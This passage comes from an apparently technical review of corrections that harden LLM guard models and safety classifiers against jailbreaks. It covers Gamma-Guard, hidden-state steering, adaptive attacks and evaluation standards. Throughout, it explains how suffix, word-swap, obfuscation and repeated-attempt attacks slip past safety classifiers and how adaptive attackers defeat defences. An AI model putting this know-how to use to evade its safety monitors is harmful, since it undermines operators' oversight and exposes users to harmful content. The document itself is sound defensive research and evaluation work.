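and passes x + γΔ(x) to the first layer of the guard. The matrix W₁ compresses a token embedding from 4,096 numbers to 512, the maximum replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ expands the result to 4,096 numbers again. The two matrices hold about 4.2 million weights, or 0.05% of a guard with 8 billion parameters. Lv and colleagues report that the whole system makes a check about 2% slower.

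The strength γ starts close to zero, so the guard's verdicts are unchanged at first. It can't start at exactly zero because W₂ does. If both did, their gradients (the slopes used to adjust weights during training) would stay at zero, and neither would ever change.

The repair treats a token the same way in an attack as in an ordinary sentence, although Lv and colleagues describe it as activating only on attacks or unfamiliar input. After training, γ is a single fixed number, and the module processes each token embedding separately. Llama models add no information about position to these embeddings, so the module's output depends only on which token it is given. An operator could therefore compute one replacement vector for every token in the vocabulary in advance and store them as a new embedding table.

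The second part corrects the attention weights. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, and an exponential function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Gamma-Guard adds a learned correction between −1 and 1 to each score, which multiplies the corresponding weight by between 0.37 and 2.72 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If the harmful words in a text receive 10% of the attention and an attacker's suffix receives 90%, the strongest possible correction would add 1 to the harmful words' scores and subtract 1 from the suffix's, raising the harmful words' share to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.33) = 45%.

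The third part is a low-pass filter on the hidden states of the first few layers. It splits a sequence of numbers into slow and fast variation and discards the fast part. For example, if it kept only the slowest component of the sequence 1, 1, 1, 5, the result would be 2, 2, 2, 2. The published formula doesn't make clear whether the sequence runs along the tokens of the text or along the numbers within one vector. If it runs along the tokens, the filter would blur an odd token into its neighbours, but it would also blur ordinary text, which changes sharply from one token to the next. If it runs within a vector, "fast" and "slow" would mean very little, because the order of the numbers is arbitrary. The paper doesn't report the cutoff, the number of filtered layers, or any test of the system without the filter.

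Lv and colleagues trained the added weights on 300 original texts and 300 attacked ones, which had appended suffixes, swapped words or rewritten sentences. The training adjusted the weights until the corrected guard's output probabilities matched a target from the original guard. As printed, the formula compares the two guards on the same text. For an attacked text, this would train the corrected guard to repeat the original guard's mistake, and the best solution would be to change nothing. Presumably the target was the original guard's output on the text before the attack.

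### Can the repair cancel a disturbance?

Lv and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the embedding repair should suppress noise. Suppose an attack changes a vector from x to x + ε, where ε is small. To a first approximation, the module's output then changes by

(I + γJ)ε,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of Δ at x. They argue that this change is much smaller than ε because γ is below 1 and the narrow middle layer keeps J small.

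This conclusion doesn't follow, because when γJ is small, (I + γJ)ε is nearly equal to ε and the disturbance passes through almost unchanged. The module cancels most of the disturbance only where γJ is close to −I. Along a direction in which γJ multiplies by −0.1, 90% of the disturbance remains, while at −0.9, 10% remains. At +0.1, the disturbance grows by 10%. The design doesn't guarantee a value near −1, so any suppression has to come from training.

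The narrow middle layer also limits the module to cancelling disturbances in at most 512 of the 4,096 dimensions around any given vector, because all its information passes through 512 numbers. The limit is lower where the maximum has set some of those numbers to zero. If a disturbance points in a random direction, removing it completely from 512 dimensions would typically still leave √(3,584/4,096) ≈ 94% of its length.

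This limit may not matter much, because attacks don't move vectors in random directions. If the harmful displacements mostly lie in a few dozen directions, 512 are more than enough. Cancelling a direction also erases the differences between ordinary tokens along it, which is a harder problem. Project-and-rescale loses little this way because ordinary text embeddings hardly differ along the mean direction. Gamma-Guard has to use 600 texts to find directions along which ordinary token embeddings also differ little.

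The small-disturbance analysis doesn't fit typed attacks very well. Swapping a word replaces its vector with a different row of the embedding table, which is usually a large change. An appended token has no original vector to restore, so the repair can at most give it a vector that has little influence on the later layers.

### Results under twelve attacks

Lv and colleagues tested the system on Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 2, both with 8 billion parameters. They took the texts from XSTest, BeaverTails (a collection of questions and chatbot answers) and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests). Of the twelve attacks, two append a suffix, seven swap words and three rewrite whole sentences. They used 100 examples of each attack per dataset.

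For comparison, they adapted STShield, a defence that makes a chatbot append a safety marker to its answer. They note that STShield was not designed for guard models. The attacked columns in the table show averages over the twelve attacks.

| Guard | Dataset | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, STShield | Attacked, Gamma-Guard | Clean, Gamma-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 2.8% | 72.2% | 94.2% | 92% |
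| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 2.0% | 69.6% | 92.3% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 | AdvBench | 22.2% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 5.2% | 69.7% | 95.1% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2 | XSTest | 14.8% | 68.5% | 84.4% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2 | AdvBench | 1.0% | 70.1% | 77.8% | 94% |

These averages come from the individual results. The paper's text puts the undefended guards at 3% or less, but Llama Guard 3 is above 3% on AdvBench. The text also attributes two of Llama Guard 2's averages to the wrong datasets.

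The gains are very large for both guards on all three datasets. On AdvBench, Llama Guard 3 was least accurate against sentence rewriting, with 66% to 80% accuracy under the three rewriting attacks and at least 87% under the other nine. We would expect this when embeddings are repaired token by token, because a rewritten sentence may contain no unusual tokens.

Both undefended guards score 100% on clean texts because of how Lv and colleagues chose the labels. They accepted a label only if Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check agreed, so the test excludes any text that Llama Guard 3 gets wrong. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score of only 68% on BeaverTails and 90% on XSTest responses when measured against the benchmarks' own labels.

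For Llama Guard 3, the clean accuracy of 92% is the share of texts on which the corrected guard still agrees with the original. The module can only lower the score on this test, because the original guard classified every text correctly. The test also leaves out disputed texts near the decision boundary, where a small change to the vectors is most likely to flip the verdict. With 100 texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 8 lost points are missed harmful texts and how many are false alarms, so it's unclear what the loss would mean for an operator.

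The same problem affects the attacked results. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on it under every attack. The clean results on XSTest make it unlikely that the guard flags everything, but a general shift towards "unsafe" could account for part of the gain. Measuring false positive rates on harmless texts with and without an appended suffix would show whether it does.

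The training and test texts came from the same three datasets and the same broad types of attack, so the results provide little evidence of how the module handles other types, such as role-play, encoded text or requests in another language. Training the module on suffixes and word swaps and testing it on rewriting would have helped. Lv and colleagues also don't report searching for new attacks against the corrected guard, which could change the results a lot. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), the accuracy of an uncorrected Llama Guard 3 on harmful prompts fell from 100% to 2% when a suffix attack targeted the guard as well as the main model.

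### How much the embedding repair contributes

To separate the effects of the embedding repair and the attention correction, Lv and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They tested Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails with two suffix attacks and three word-swapping attacks. They kept the embedding repair on throughout and varied how many of the 32 layers had an attention correction.

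| Attention correction | Accuracy under the five attacks | Average | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58–72% | 66% | 94% |
| Every layer | 94–98% | 96% | 90% |
| Every 5th layer | 94–98% | 97% | 92% |
| Every 10th layer | 86–98% | 92% | 90% |
| Every 15th layer | 86–98% | 92% | 90% |

Without any defence, the average for these five attacks is 6%. The embedding repair alone raises it by about 60 percentage points and gives the best clean accuracy, but about a third of the attacks still get through. Adding the attention correction raises the average by about another 30 points if it is applied to every layer or every 5th layer, and by about 25 if it is applied only to every 10th or 15th layer.

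The attention correction probably helps because reducing later tokens' attention to a suffix comes close to deleting the suffix, whereas the embedding repair replaces each token's vector but leaves the tokens in the text. The experiment has no condition with the attention correction alone, so it doesn't show whether the embedding repair is still needed when the attention correction is used.

Small differences in the table mean little. Lv and colleagues recommend a correction every five layers and apparently used that setting for the main results too, yet accuracy under one of the word-swapping attacks is 96% in the ablation and 90% in the main results. The clean accuracies differ by at most 4 points, which is four texts if the clean set also has 100.

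### Other learned repairs

No published study appears to have replicated Gamma-Guard or tested another embedding-repair method on a guard model. The most similar methods protect classifiers for other tasks.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, placed a denoiser between an encoder such as BERT and its classification head. They trained it to predict random noise added to the hidden states of clean texts, so this stage involved no attacks. In use, the system makes ten copies of a text's hidden states, adds weak noise to each, runs five denoising steps and averages the results before classification. The researchers had already trained the underlying classifier on inputs altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training.

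TextFooler, a word-swapping attack, reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on news articles to 10.2%. Accuracy under attack was 54.7% with adversarial training and 84.5% with the denoiser. On film reviews, it was 7.7% with no defense, 44.2% with adversarial training and 82.1% with the denoiser. The denoiser changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. The attack queried the defended classifier to find words to swap, which makes this a stricter test than one with stored attacks. But TextFooler relies on changes in the classifier's scores to choose those words, and random noise blurs those changes. The number of queries per attack doubled on the news articles and quadrupled on the film reviews. Some of the gain may therefore come from misleading the search and not from repairing the vectors. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, found no published attack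 designed to defeat this denoiser.

A more direct comparison with retraining comes from He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They turned three language models into classifiers and froze them, then trained a small correction to the hidden states at one layer:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R define a few directions in the space of hidden states. The formula replaces the hidden state's coordinates in those directions, Rh, with the learned values Wh + b. The reported parameter counts imply about 64 directions, compared with 4,096 dimensions in the largest model. Training repeatedly searched for the most damaging change to the hidden states of the last 20 tokens and adjusted the correction to withstand it.

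The table shows how often GCG suffixes changed the output of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. He and colleagues optimised the suffixes against the complete defended model. "Full retraining" means applying the same kind of adversarial training to all the model's weights.

| Model | No defence | Full retraining | Small correction | Clean accuracy, small correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
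| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 98% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 94% |

A correction in about 64 directions stopped most of the attacks, which suggests that Gamma-Guard's limit of 512 isn't a serious obstacle. Full retraining was clearly better, but part of the gap arose because He and colleagues saved computation by searching for damaging changes on a pruned copy of each model. When they used the full copy of Pythia, the attack success rate was 26% instead of 33%.

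Suffixes of random tokens succeeded 5% of the time on Llama, 14% on Pythia and 38% on Qwen, where they worked more often than the optimised suffixes. He and colleagues suggest that random suffixes disturb the hidden states in a wider range of ways than the search did during training. A repair such as Gamma-Guard, which is trained on a few types of attack, could have the same weakness.

He and colleagues also tested where to apply the correction. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when they corrected only the last token, and 26% when they corrected the last 20. Attention carries the disturbance from the uncorrected suffix tokens into the last token at the next layer. Correcting early and middle layers worked much better than correcting a late layer, where the disturbance had already spread through most of the network. This layer comparison is better evidence for early repair than the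 Llama Guard comparison, though it comes from a film-review classifier.

### Changing the guard's own weights

An operator with attacked texts to train on could instead fine-tune the guard itself. That also leaves the main model unchanged, so the choice between a repair module and fine-tuning depends on how well each works and the resources each requires. The Gamma-Guard paper mentions an advantage over full fine-tuning but reports no experiment comparing the two on the same 600 texts.

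Two posts by Zenity Labs, a security research group, describe both approaches on safety classifiers. In *The Geometry of Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, the attacks hid malicious requests in structured data, and their hidden states pointed in a different direction from those of the same kind of request in plain language. Adding increasing amounts of a vector from the attacks' average hidden state towards the plain-language average gradually led three open safety models to block prompts they had missed. This is a detection-time correction of hidden states, and it suggests that their position affects the verdict. But the post doesn't report detection rates or the vector's effect on harmless structured data.

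The follow-up, Zenity Labs' *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, instead changes the weights of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model processes. The classifier detected only about 30% of the 208,095 attacks in the LLMail-Inject collection. The researcher fine-tuned it to move the hidden states of missed attacks towards those of detected ones. The post reports that the new version detected 99.2% of attacks from the same collection and 1,826 of 1,841 earlier misses. The second figure is also 99.2%, so the first may cover only previously missed attacks.

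On other datasets, the fine-tuned classifier had the highest AUC of the models compared, but it also gave very high scores to harmless inputs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ProtectAI's classifier did better. Zenity Labs recommends the method for logging and for systems with human review, but not for automatic blocking. The high scores may have arisen because the training set contained only attacks, so nothing in it kept the scores of harmless inputs from shifting. Gamma-Guard uses its 300 original texts to prevent such shifts.

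Other researchers fine-tune the guard on both harmful and harmless prompts and renew the attacks as training proceeds. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attack program disguises prompts of both kinds until Qwen3Guard misclassifies them, and the guard then trains on those prompts. Because both kinds are disguised, the guard can't learn to treat a disguise as a sign of harm. *WARD* (2026) applies a similar procedure to a guard for AI agents that browse the web. That guard caught nearly all attacks containing instructions aimed at the guard itself, though none had appeared in its training data, and it also faced attacks that adapted to it. This is stronger evidence of robustness than exists for any embedding repair. A repair module's main advantages are that the operator can train it on little data and remove it without changing the guard's weights.

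### Correcting the hidden layers of generators

Most recent work on run-time correction concerns text generators. For example, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, change the hidden states of a chatbot while it writes, without training anything. Their method measures how widely the model spreads its attention. For attention shares p₁, p₂ and so on over n tokens, it computes the entropy

H = −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

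which is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if every token gets an equal share. The method takes the entropy at the end of the prompt as a baseline. If the entropy rises above this baseline and stays there during the answer, a control value C between 0 and 1 rises too.

A transformer layer adds an update R to the hidden states it receives. At one chosen layer, the method multiplies this update by

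ω = 1 − βC, but never less than −1,

where β sets the sensitivity. With β = 2, for example, C = 0.5 removes the layer's update completely and C = 0.75 reverses half of it.

Dang and colleagues tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak. The share of jailbreaks that failed rose from 38% to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 41% to 98% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 89% for Gemma-2-9B. Refusals of harmless prompts on sensitive topics fell in all three models, to 1.4%, 0.6% and 6.8% respectively. Text generation speed fell by about 6% in a test on the Llama model. The method did much less on some other models, such as Qwen3-8B, where the share of failed jailbreaks rose only from 67% to 68%.

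In the ablation, the Llama model refused 78% of the harmless prompts when the baseline from the prompt was removed. When the method could only shrink the layer's update and not reverse it, 42% of jailbreaks failed, barely more than with the undefended model. This suggests that the method works more by deliberately disrupting one layer than by restoring the undisturbed hidden states. Dang and colleagues tested only attacks that didn't take the defence into account, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

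The method would not work on a guard like Llama Guard without changes. It needs an answer long enough for C to build up, but Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token. At that point the most recent text is still the end of the prompt, so if the entropy and its baseline cover the same number of tokens, they are equal and there is no rise to detect.

*CLEAR* (2026) faces a different obstacle. It collects hidden states from harmless prompts, finds the main directions in which they vary, and projects suspicious hidden states onto those directions. This may return an attacked prompt to a region where a generator behaves normally, but in a guard it could make harmful text look more like harmless text, which is what the attacker wants. A repair for a classifier has to move the vector back towards the one the same text would produce without the attack, whether or not that text is harmful.

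In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), small trained modules with about 0.01% as many parameters as the generator steer it away from harmful answers, and an operator can raise their strength for a user who keeps trying to jailbreak it. An operator could easily adjust Gamma-Guard's γ in the same way, setting it low for most traffic and higher for suspicious accounts. Lv and colleagues report results only for the value that training produced.

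Repairing the hidden states may also be unnecessary if they already reveal the attack. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) examined nine kinds of jailbreak in three generators with 7 billion parameters each. In plots of the hidden states, optimised jailbreaks formed clusters separate from harmless prompts at every depth, usually farther away than plain harmful requests. The researchers therefore trained a support vector machine on the last token's hidden state at one layer and refused any prompt it flagged. A guard could use the same signal to block text that looks attacked without first recovering the original text.

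## What changes when the attacker knows the correction

In most of the tests described so far, the attackers prepared their inputs against a system without the correction. An attacker who learns that the operator subtracts a mean, adds noise or runs a repair module can search for inputs that still get past the classifier. The results of those tests don't predict how often that search will succeed.

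### A corrected classifier is still a classifier

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write many defences as f(g(x)), where a function g cleans up the input x and an existing classifier f labels the result. Detection-time corrections have this form, with an embedding as x. For a repair inside a guard model, f is everything after the repair. An argument about such defences then takes four steps:

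1. A fixed correction g turns each embedding into exactly one corrected embedding.
2. The classifier f gives every embedding one verdict. The combination h(x) = f(g(x)) therefore does too, so h is itself a classifier.
3. Trained classifiers generally have blind spots, meaning inputs that they label wrongly. The blind spots of h are the embeddings that g moves to places where f is wrong.
4. Old attacks come from the blind spots of f. Running them through h measures how many of those the correction closes, but misses any embedding that f labels correctly and h doesn't.

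Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible suffixes get a harmful prompt past f. After the correction, only one of those 20 still works, but 15 of the other 980 now do. In a test on the old attacks, attack success would fall from 100% to 5%. But an attacker who searches again would find 16 working suffixes, down from 20.

The first two steps are true by definition. The third is a generalisation from experience, and it doesn't establish how many blind spots h has or how hard they are to find. The argument therefore doesn't show whether a given correction works well, only that testing it on old attacks can't settle the question.

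### Replies to the argument

Still, h may have far fewer blind spots than f. For example, the small trained correction by He and colleagues stopped most of the suffixes they had optimised against the corrected film-review classifier. A certified radius also holds even when the attacker knows the whole defence.

Randomness is another possible obstacle, since an attacker can't predict the noise the operator draws. But the average over draws is again a fixed function, so the attacker can optimize against it to find an input that gets through on most draws. They can also submit the same input repeatedly. If it gets through on 30% of draws, at least one of ten attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The operator could prevent this by always using the same noise for the same text, but the attacker could then get new noise by slightly changing the wording.

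Keeping the correction secret also makes the attack harder, though not by much for the simplest corrections. Anyone who has the embedding model can estimate its mean direction from a small sample of texts. Hiding the choice of embedding model may not help much either. Liang and colleagues found that one trigger suffix from sentence-t5-base reduced the AUC of a classifier built on a different, much larger embedding model from 0.86 to 0.59. The best suffix they found on the larger model itself reduced it to 0.60. A privately trained repair module is harder to copy because its weights depend on the operator's own data.

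The reply that best fits jailbreaks is that attackers who can only type text can reach only some embeddings, so a blind spot that contains no text is of no use to them. However, a vocabulary of 32,100 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token suffixes, so nobody can assume that a blind spot contains no text without searching it.

### Removing one direction leaves all the others

The argument applies easily to subtract-and-rescale (R1) and project-and-rescale (R2). A sentence-t5-base embedding has 768 dimensions, and R2 removes one of them, so a random displacement keeps more than 99.9% of its length.

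For a linear head, the benefit depends on how much the head relied on the removed direction. Let c be the cosine between the weight vector w and the mean direction. Removing the component along the mean direction shortens w to |w|√(1 − c²). If the totals of ordinary texts stay the same, their margins grow by a factor of

1/√(1 − c²).

The margins more than double when c = 0.9 and grow by 15% when c = 0.5. They grow by less than 0.1% when the weight vector has no particular relation to the mean direction. R2 can therefore protect strongly against trigger suffixes while barely changing the shortest displacement that defeats the classifier.

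The rescaling doesn't improve on this. R2 stretches the part of an ordinary embedding that carries the meaning by a factor of about 1.9. A displacement of length 0.1 at right angles to the mean direction grows to about 0.19. The distances between harmful and harmless texts grow by the same factor, so the classifier is no better at resisting this displacement.

On a globe with the mean direction at the north pole, R2 moves every embedding along its meridian to the equator, which discards the latitude and keeps the longitude. Meridians converge towards the pole, so the same sideways displacement changes the longitude more there, and R2 therefore makes embeddings near the pole more sensitive to any remaining disturbance. Ordinary texts lie about 32 degrees from the pole, and texts with a strong trigger suffix about 20 degrees. A sideways displacement of 0.1 turns the corrected embedding of an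 ordinary text by about 11 degrees and that of a text with the suffix by about 16 degrees. Before applying the correction, an operator could flag texts whose embeddings lie unusually close to the pole.

R1 only rearranges the points of the sphere, so it discards nothing. This is because the mean μ is shorter than 1 and therefore lies inside the sphere, and every ray from μ meets the sphere at exactly one point. For every point that the head misclassifies, R1 still maps some original embedding to it, although there may be no text with that embedding.

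The test of R1 under attack also left out the largest displacements in the same study. Liang and colleagues tested R1 on sentence-t5-base, where the strongest suffix for separating a text from its paraphrase lowered the average similarity between the two from 0.96 to 0.89. On the embedding model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a suffix of this kind lowered it from 0.97 to 0.34. These averages don't measure how much of the movement was along the mean direction, so it is unclear whether R1 or R2 would undo it.

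### When two texts share an embedding

No correction or classifier that uses only the embedding can distinguish a harmful text from a harmless text with the same embedding v. Any correction g maps v to the same g(v) for both texts, so the classifier gives both the same verdict.

Randomness doesn't help here. Suppose that, of all the texts an operator receives, a share a are harmful texts with embedding v and a share b are harmless texts with the same embedding. If the classifier blocks v with probability q, its share of errors from these texts is

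a(1 − q) + bq,

which is never less than the smaller of a and b.

Exact collisions seem to be extremely rare in models that process text from left to right, such as Llama Guard. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard training, such a model gives different prompts different last-token vectors with probability 1. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models. The proof assumes that the weights haven't been rounded to fewer bits and that no two tokens have identical embeddings. It doesn't cover models like BERT, which read in both directions, or the averaging of token vectors.

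Different vectors can still be too close to separate reliably. If the embeddings of a harmful and a harmless text are 0.000001 apart, a linear head needs a weight vector of length at least 2,000,000 to score them 1 and −1. Rounding errors could then change the classification.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could change what almost any image showed without changing an image classifier's hidden activations. This is easier with images than with text, because an image can vary almost continuously while a text can only change by whole tokens, so the result may not carry over to text.

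The limit applies only to the vector that the operator corrects. A single text embedding may have lost a distinction that the sequence of token embeddings still contains, so a repair at the start of a guard model has more information to work with than a correction of the final vector. The operator also has the text and could run a second embedding model on it. R2 instead removes information, because it maps all embeddings on the same meridian to the same corrected vector.

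### Obfuscated prompts close to clean ones

Mashaido and Das (2026) argue in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* that a similar collapse happens in prompt-injection detectors. They generated 10,000 texts for each of four classes: clean sentences, sentences with an instruction fragment at the start, sentences with one at the end, and obfuscated sentences that combined such fragments with disguised characters. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, BERT-Base and BERT-Medium to tell the four classes apart, and all three reached 99.3% or 99.4% accuracy.

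They measured distances between the final embeddings of DistilBERT, which they did not scale to length 1:

| Pair of texts | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and clean | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Clean and fragment at the end | 25.65 | 0.23 |
| Clean and obfuscated | 24.34 | 4.51 |
| Obfuscated and obfuscated | 3.33 | 6.23 |

The closest clean and obfuscated texts were 1.02 apart, less than the average distance between two clean texts, so at least one obfuscated text lies among the clean ones. Mashaido and Das call this latent embedding collapse and conclude that high accuracy can hide a fragile representation.

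The distance between the closest pair is a weak measure because it depends on two texts and can only shrink as the sample grows. The standard deviations are more informative. If about 4% of the obfuscated texts lay in the clean cluster and the rest about 25 units away, the mean distance between clean and obfuscated texts would be about 24.3, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The distances among obfuscated texts would also be close to the published figures. So the collapse probably affects about 4% of obfuscated texts.

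Many of these texts may be ones the classifier mislabelled. If the classes in the test set are the same size, a classifier with 99.3% accuracy could have mislabelled up to 2.8% of the obfuscated texts. Mashaido and Das say that the overlap occurs even when predictions are correct, but they don't report how many of the overlapping texts the classifier labelled correctly. They also applied the disguises at random, so some texts in the obfuscated class may have received very few changes.

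The result is therefore still some way from the information limit. Embeddings 1.02 apart have not collided, and if the classifier labels overlapping texts correctly, their embeddings must still differ in a way it can use. The labels also record whether a text is obfuscated, not whether it is harmful. For example, BERT's standard tokeniser deletes invisible characters, so a sentence disguised only with those gets the same embedding as the original. This is the right outcome for a safety classifier, because the two sentences mean the same thing. Evidence of the limit would require comparing harmful and harmless texts with nearly identical embeddings, which the study does not do.

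Mashaido and Das also conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. But they show only two-dimensional plots for BERT-Base and BERT-Medium, and such plots can make separate clusters appear to overlap.

### How image defences came to look stronger than they were

Researchers on image classifiers have repeatedly overestimated defences. They usually look for a classifier's blind spots by following the gradient, which indicates which small change to the input increases the error most. A defence that uses rounding, randomness or long chains of computation can make the gradient useless without removing the blind spots. The search then fails, and the defence looks strong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They circumvented six completely and one partly.

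By 2020 nearly all authors tested their defences with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined, most of which had passed such a test. Many authors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the techniques may still have merit, but that only a strong adaptive test could establish this.

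The closest precedent for correcting embeddings is a set of nine defences that adjust the image or the network while the classifier is running. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested all nine and found lower accuracy under attack for each. The table shows four of them.

| Defence | Original test | Retest | Same classifier without the defence |
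|---|---|---|---|
| Moves hidden activations towards the main directions of ordinary data | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Adds noise, removes it and averages over ten copies | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Adjusts the image until an attack detector finds it normal | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Adjusts the image to fit learned natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

The first defence is the most similar to a repair of hidden states. Its creators had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues repeated the original test on their own copy of the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy, which fell to 5.6% when they included the defence in the attack. The second resembles DiffuseDef, the denoiser for text classifiers. It lost half of its reported accuracy but was still much better than no defence, which supports the reply that a correction can remove some blind spots. The last two, like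 two others among the nine, made fairly robust classifiers slightly worse.

Croce and colleagues also tested the fourth defence with its random numbers fixed, to measure how much randomness contributed to its accuracy. Accuracy under attack fell from 58.4% to 56.4%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) names randomness and repeated computation as the main reasons such defences are hard to evaluate. The text denoiser has both features, so its good results should be treated with the same caution.

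### Adaptive tests of jailbreak defences since 2025

The same thing has happened in research on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

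None of the 12 defenses corrects embeddings, so the result doesn't directly measure how well such a correction works. But four of them are separate detectors that screen text, and three of those are small fine-tuned classifiers of the BERT type. An ordinary safety classifier is therefore unlikely to withstand a determined attacker, and anyone who claims that a correction changes this has the burden of proving it.

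One of the defences relied on a hidden check, and secrecy helped it somewhat. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the design and 95% when the attacker did. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones, and that training has to keep searching for new attacks as the model improves. Gamma-Guard learned from a fixed set of attacked texts, while the small correction by He and colleagues learned from a continuing search for attacks.

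*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for nine defence configurations meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Over more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can search for a known secret, but there is no equally exact test for harmful text.

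### What an adequate test would include

To test a defense adequately, researchers should first state what the attacker can access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers with full access to the model's weights and internals, those who can see its scores, and those who can see only its final output. Anyone can download Llama Guard, so a test of a correction for it should assume the attacker has full access to the guard, and preferably to the correction too. If the correction uses noise, the attacker should know the noise distribution but not the individual draws, as Athalye and colleagues assume.

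The search for attacks must run against the complete corrected classifier. An attack that accounts for the correction should do at least as well as one that ignores it. If it does worse, the search has probably failed, and the result isn't evidence of robustness. Croce and colleagues found this warning sign in two of the nine papers. They also recommend testing the corrected classifier with attacks found against the uncorrected one and with searches that don't use gradients.

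If the correction is random, the attacker should average over many draws of it during the search. The evaluators should report how often an input gets through on a single attempt and how often it gets through within several attempts.

The number of attempts can matter more than the attack method. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to the chatbot Vicuna and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. The success rate was 58% with 5 attempts, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. A success rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. They also recommend human testers. In one comparison, human testers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

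Evaluators should leave some families of attack out of both training and the choice of settings. Otherwise the test can't show whether the repair is general or works only on familiar attacks. They should also report results on clean inputs, using the same settings and threshold as for attacked inputs.

Testing the classifier together with the main model is also worthwhile because, as Hase and colleagues point out, an attacker may target both at the same time. A text that misleads the classifier but gets a useless answer from the main model still counts as a classifier failure, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

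The table applies these requirements to the main tests of each correction.

| Correction | Attacker's access | Correction included in the attack | Averaging over randomness | Search budget against the corrected system | Held-out attack families | Clean results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract-and-rescale (R1), safety classifiers | Embedding model | No | Not needed | None | No | Yes |
| Project-and-rescale (R2) | No attacked test | – | – | – | – | Yes |
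| RESTA, text generators | Stored prompts | No | No | None | Partly | Yes |
| Gamma-Guard, guard models | Existing attacks | No | Not needed | None | No | Yes |

RESTA gets "partly" because it involves no training on attacks and Hase and colleagues tested it against three kinds. However, the noise settings they highlight differ from one attack to another. R1 also needs no training on attacks, but Liang and colleagues tested it only against the trigger suffixes it was meant to stop. Lv and colleagues tested Gamma-Guard against twelve attacks of the same broad types as those in its training data.

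The missing test would take the least computation for R1 and R2. Researchers could repeat the search for trigger suffixes with the correction in place and compare the AUC with that of the uncorrected classifier under its own strongest suffixes. R1 and R2 are short formulas without randomness, and their gradients are easy to compute, so a failed search would be fairly good evidence that few working suffixes exist. Gamma-Guard's repair is differentiable too, but each step of the search would have to run through a guard with 8 billion parameters. RESTA would take the most computation, because every step would also have to average over many noisy copies.

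## What the corrections cost on ordinary inputs

Almost all the texts a safety classifier receives are ordinary, so a correction that makes it slightly less accurate on them can do more harm than it prevents by stopping attacks. Whether this harm is avoidable depends on what the correction removes from the embedding.

### When robustness has to cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input is labeled +1 or −1. Its first number equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d numbers is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Any one of these d numbers is almost useless for predicting the label, but with η = 3/√d, the sign of their average matches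 the label more than 99% of the time.

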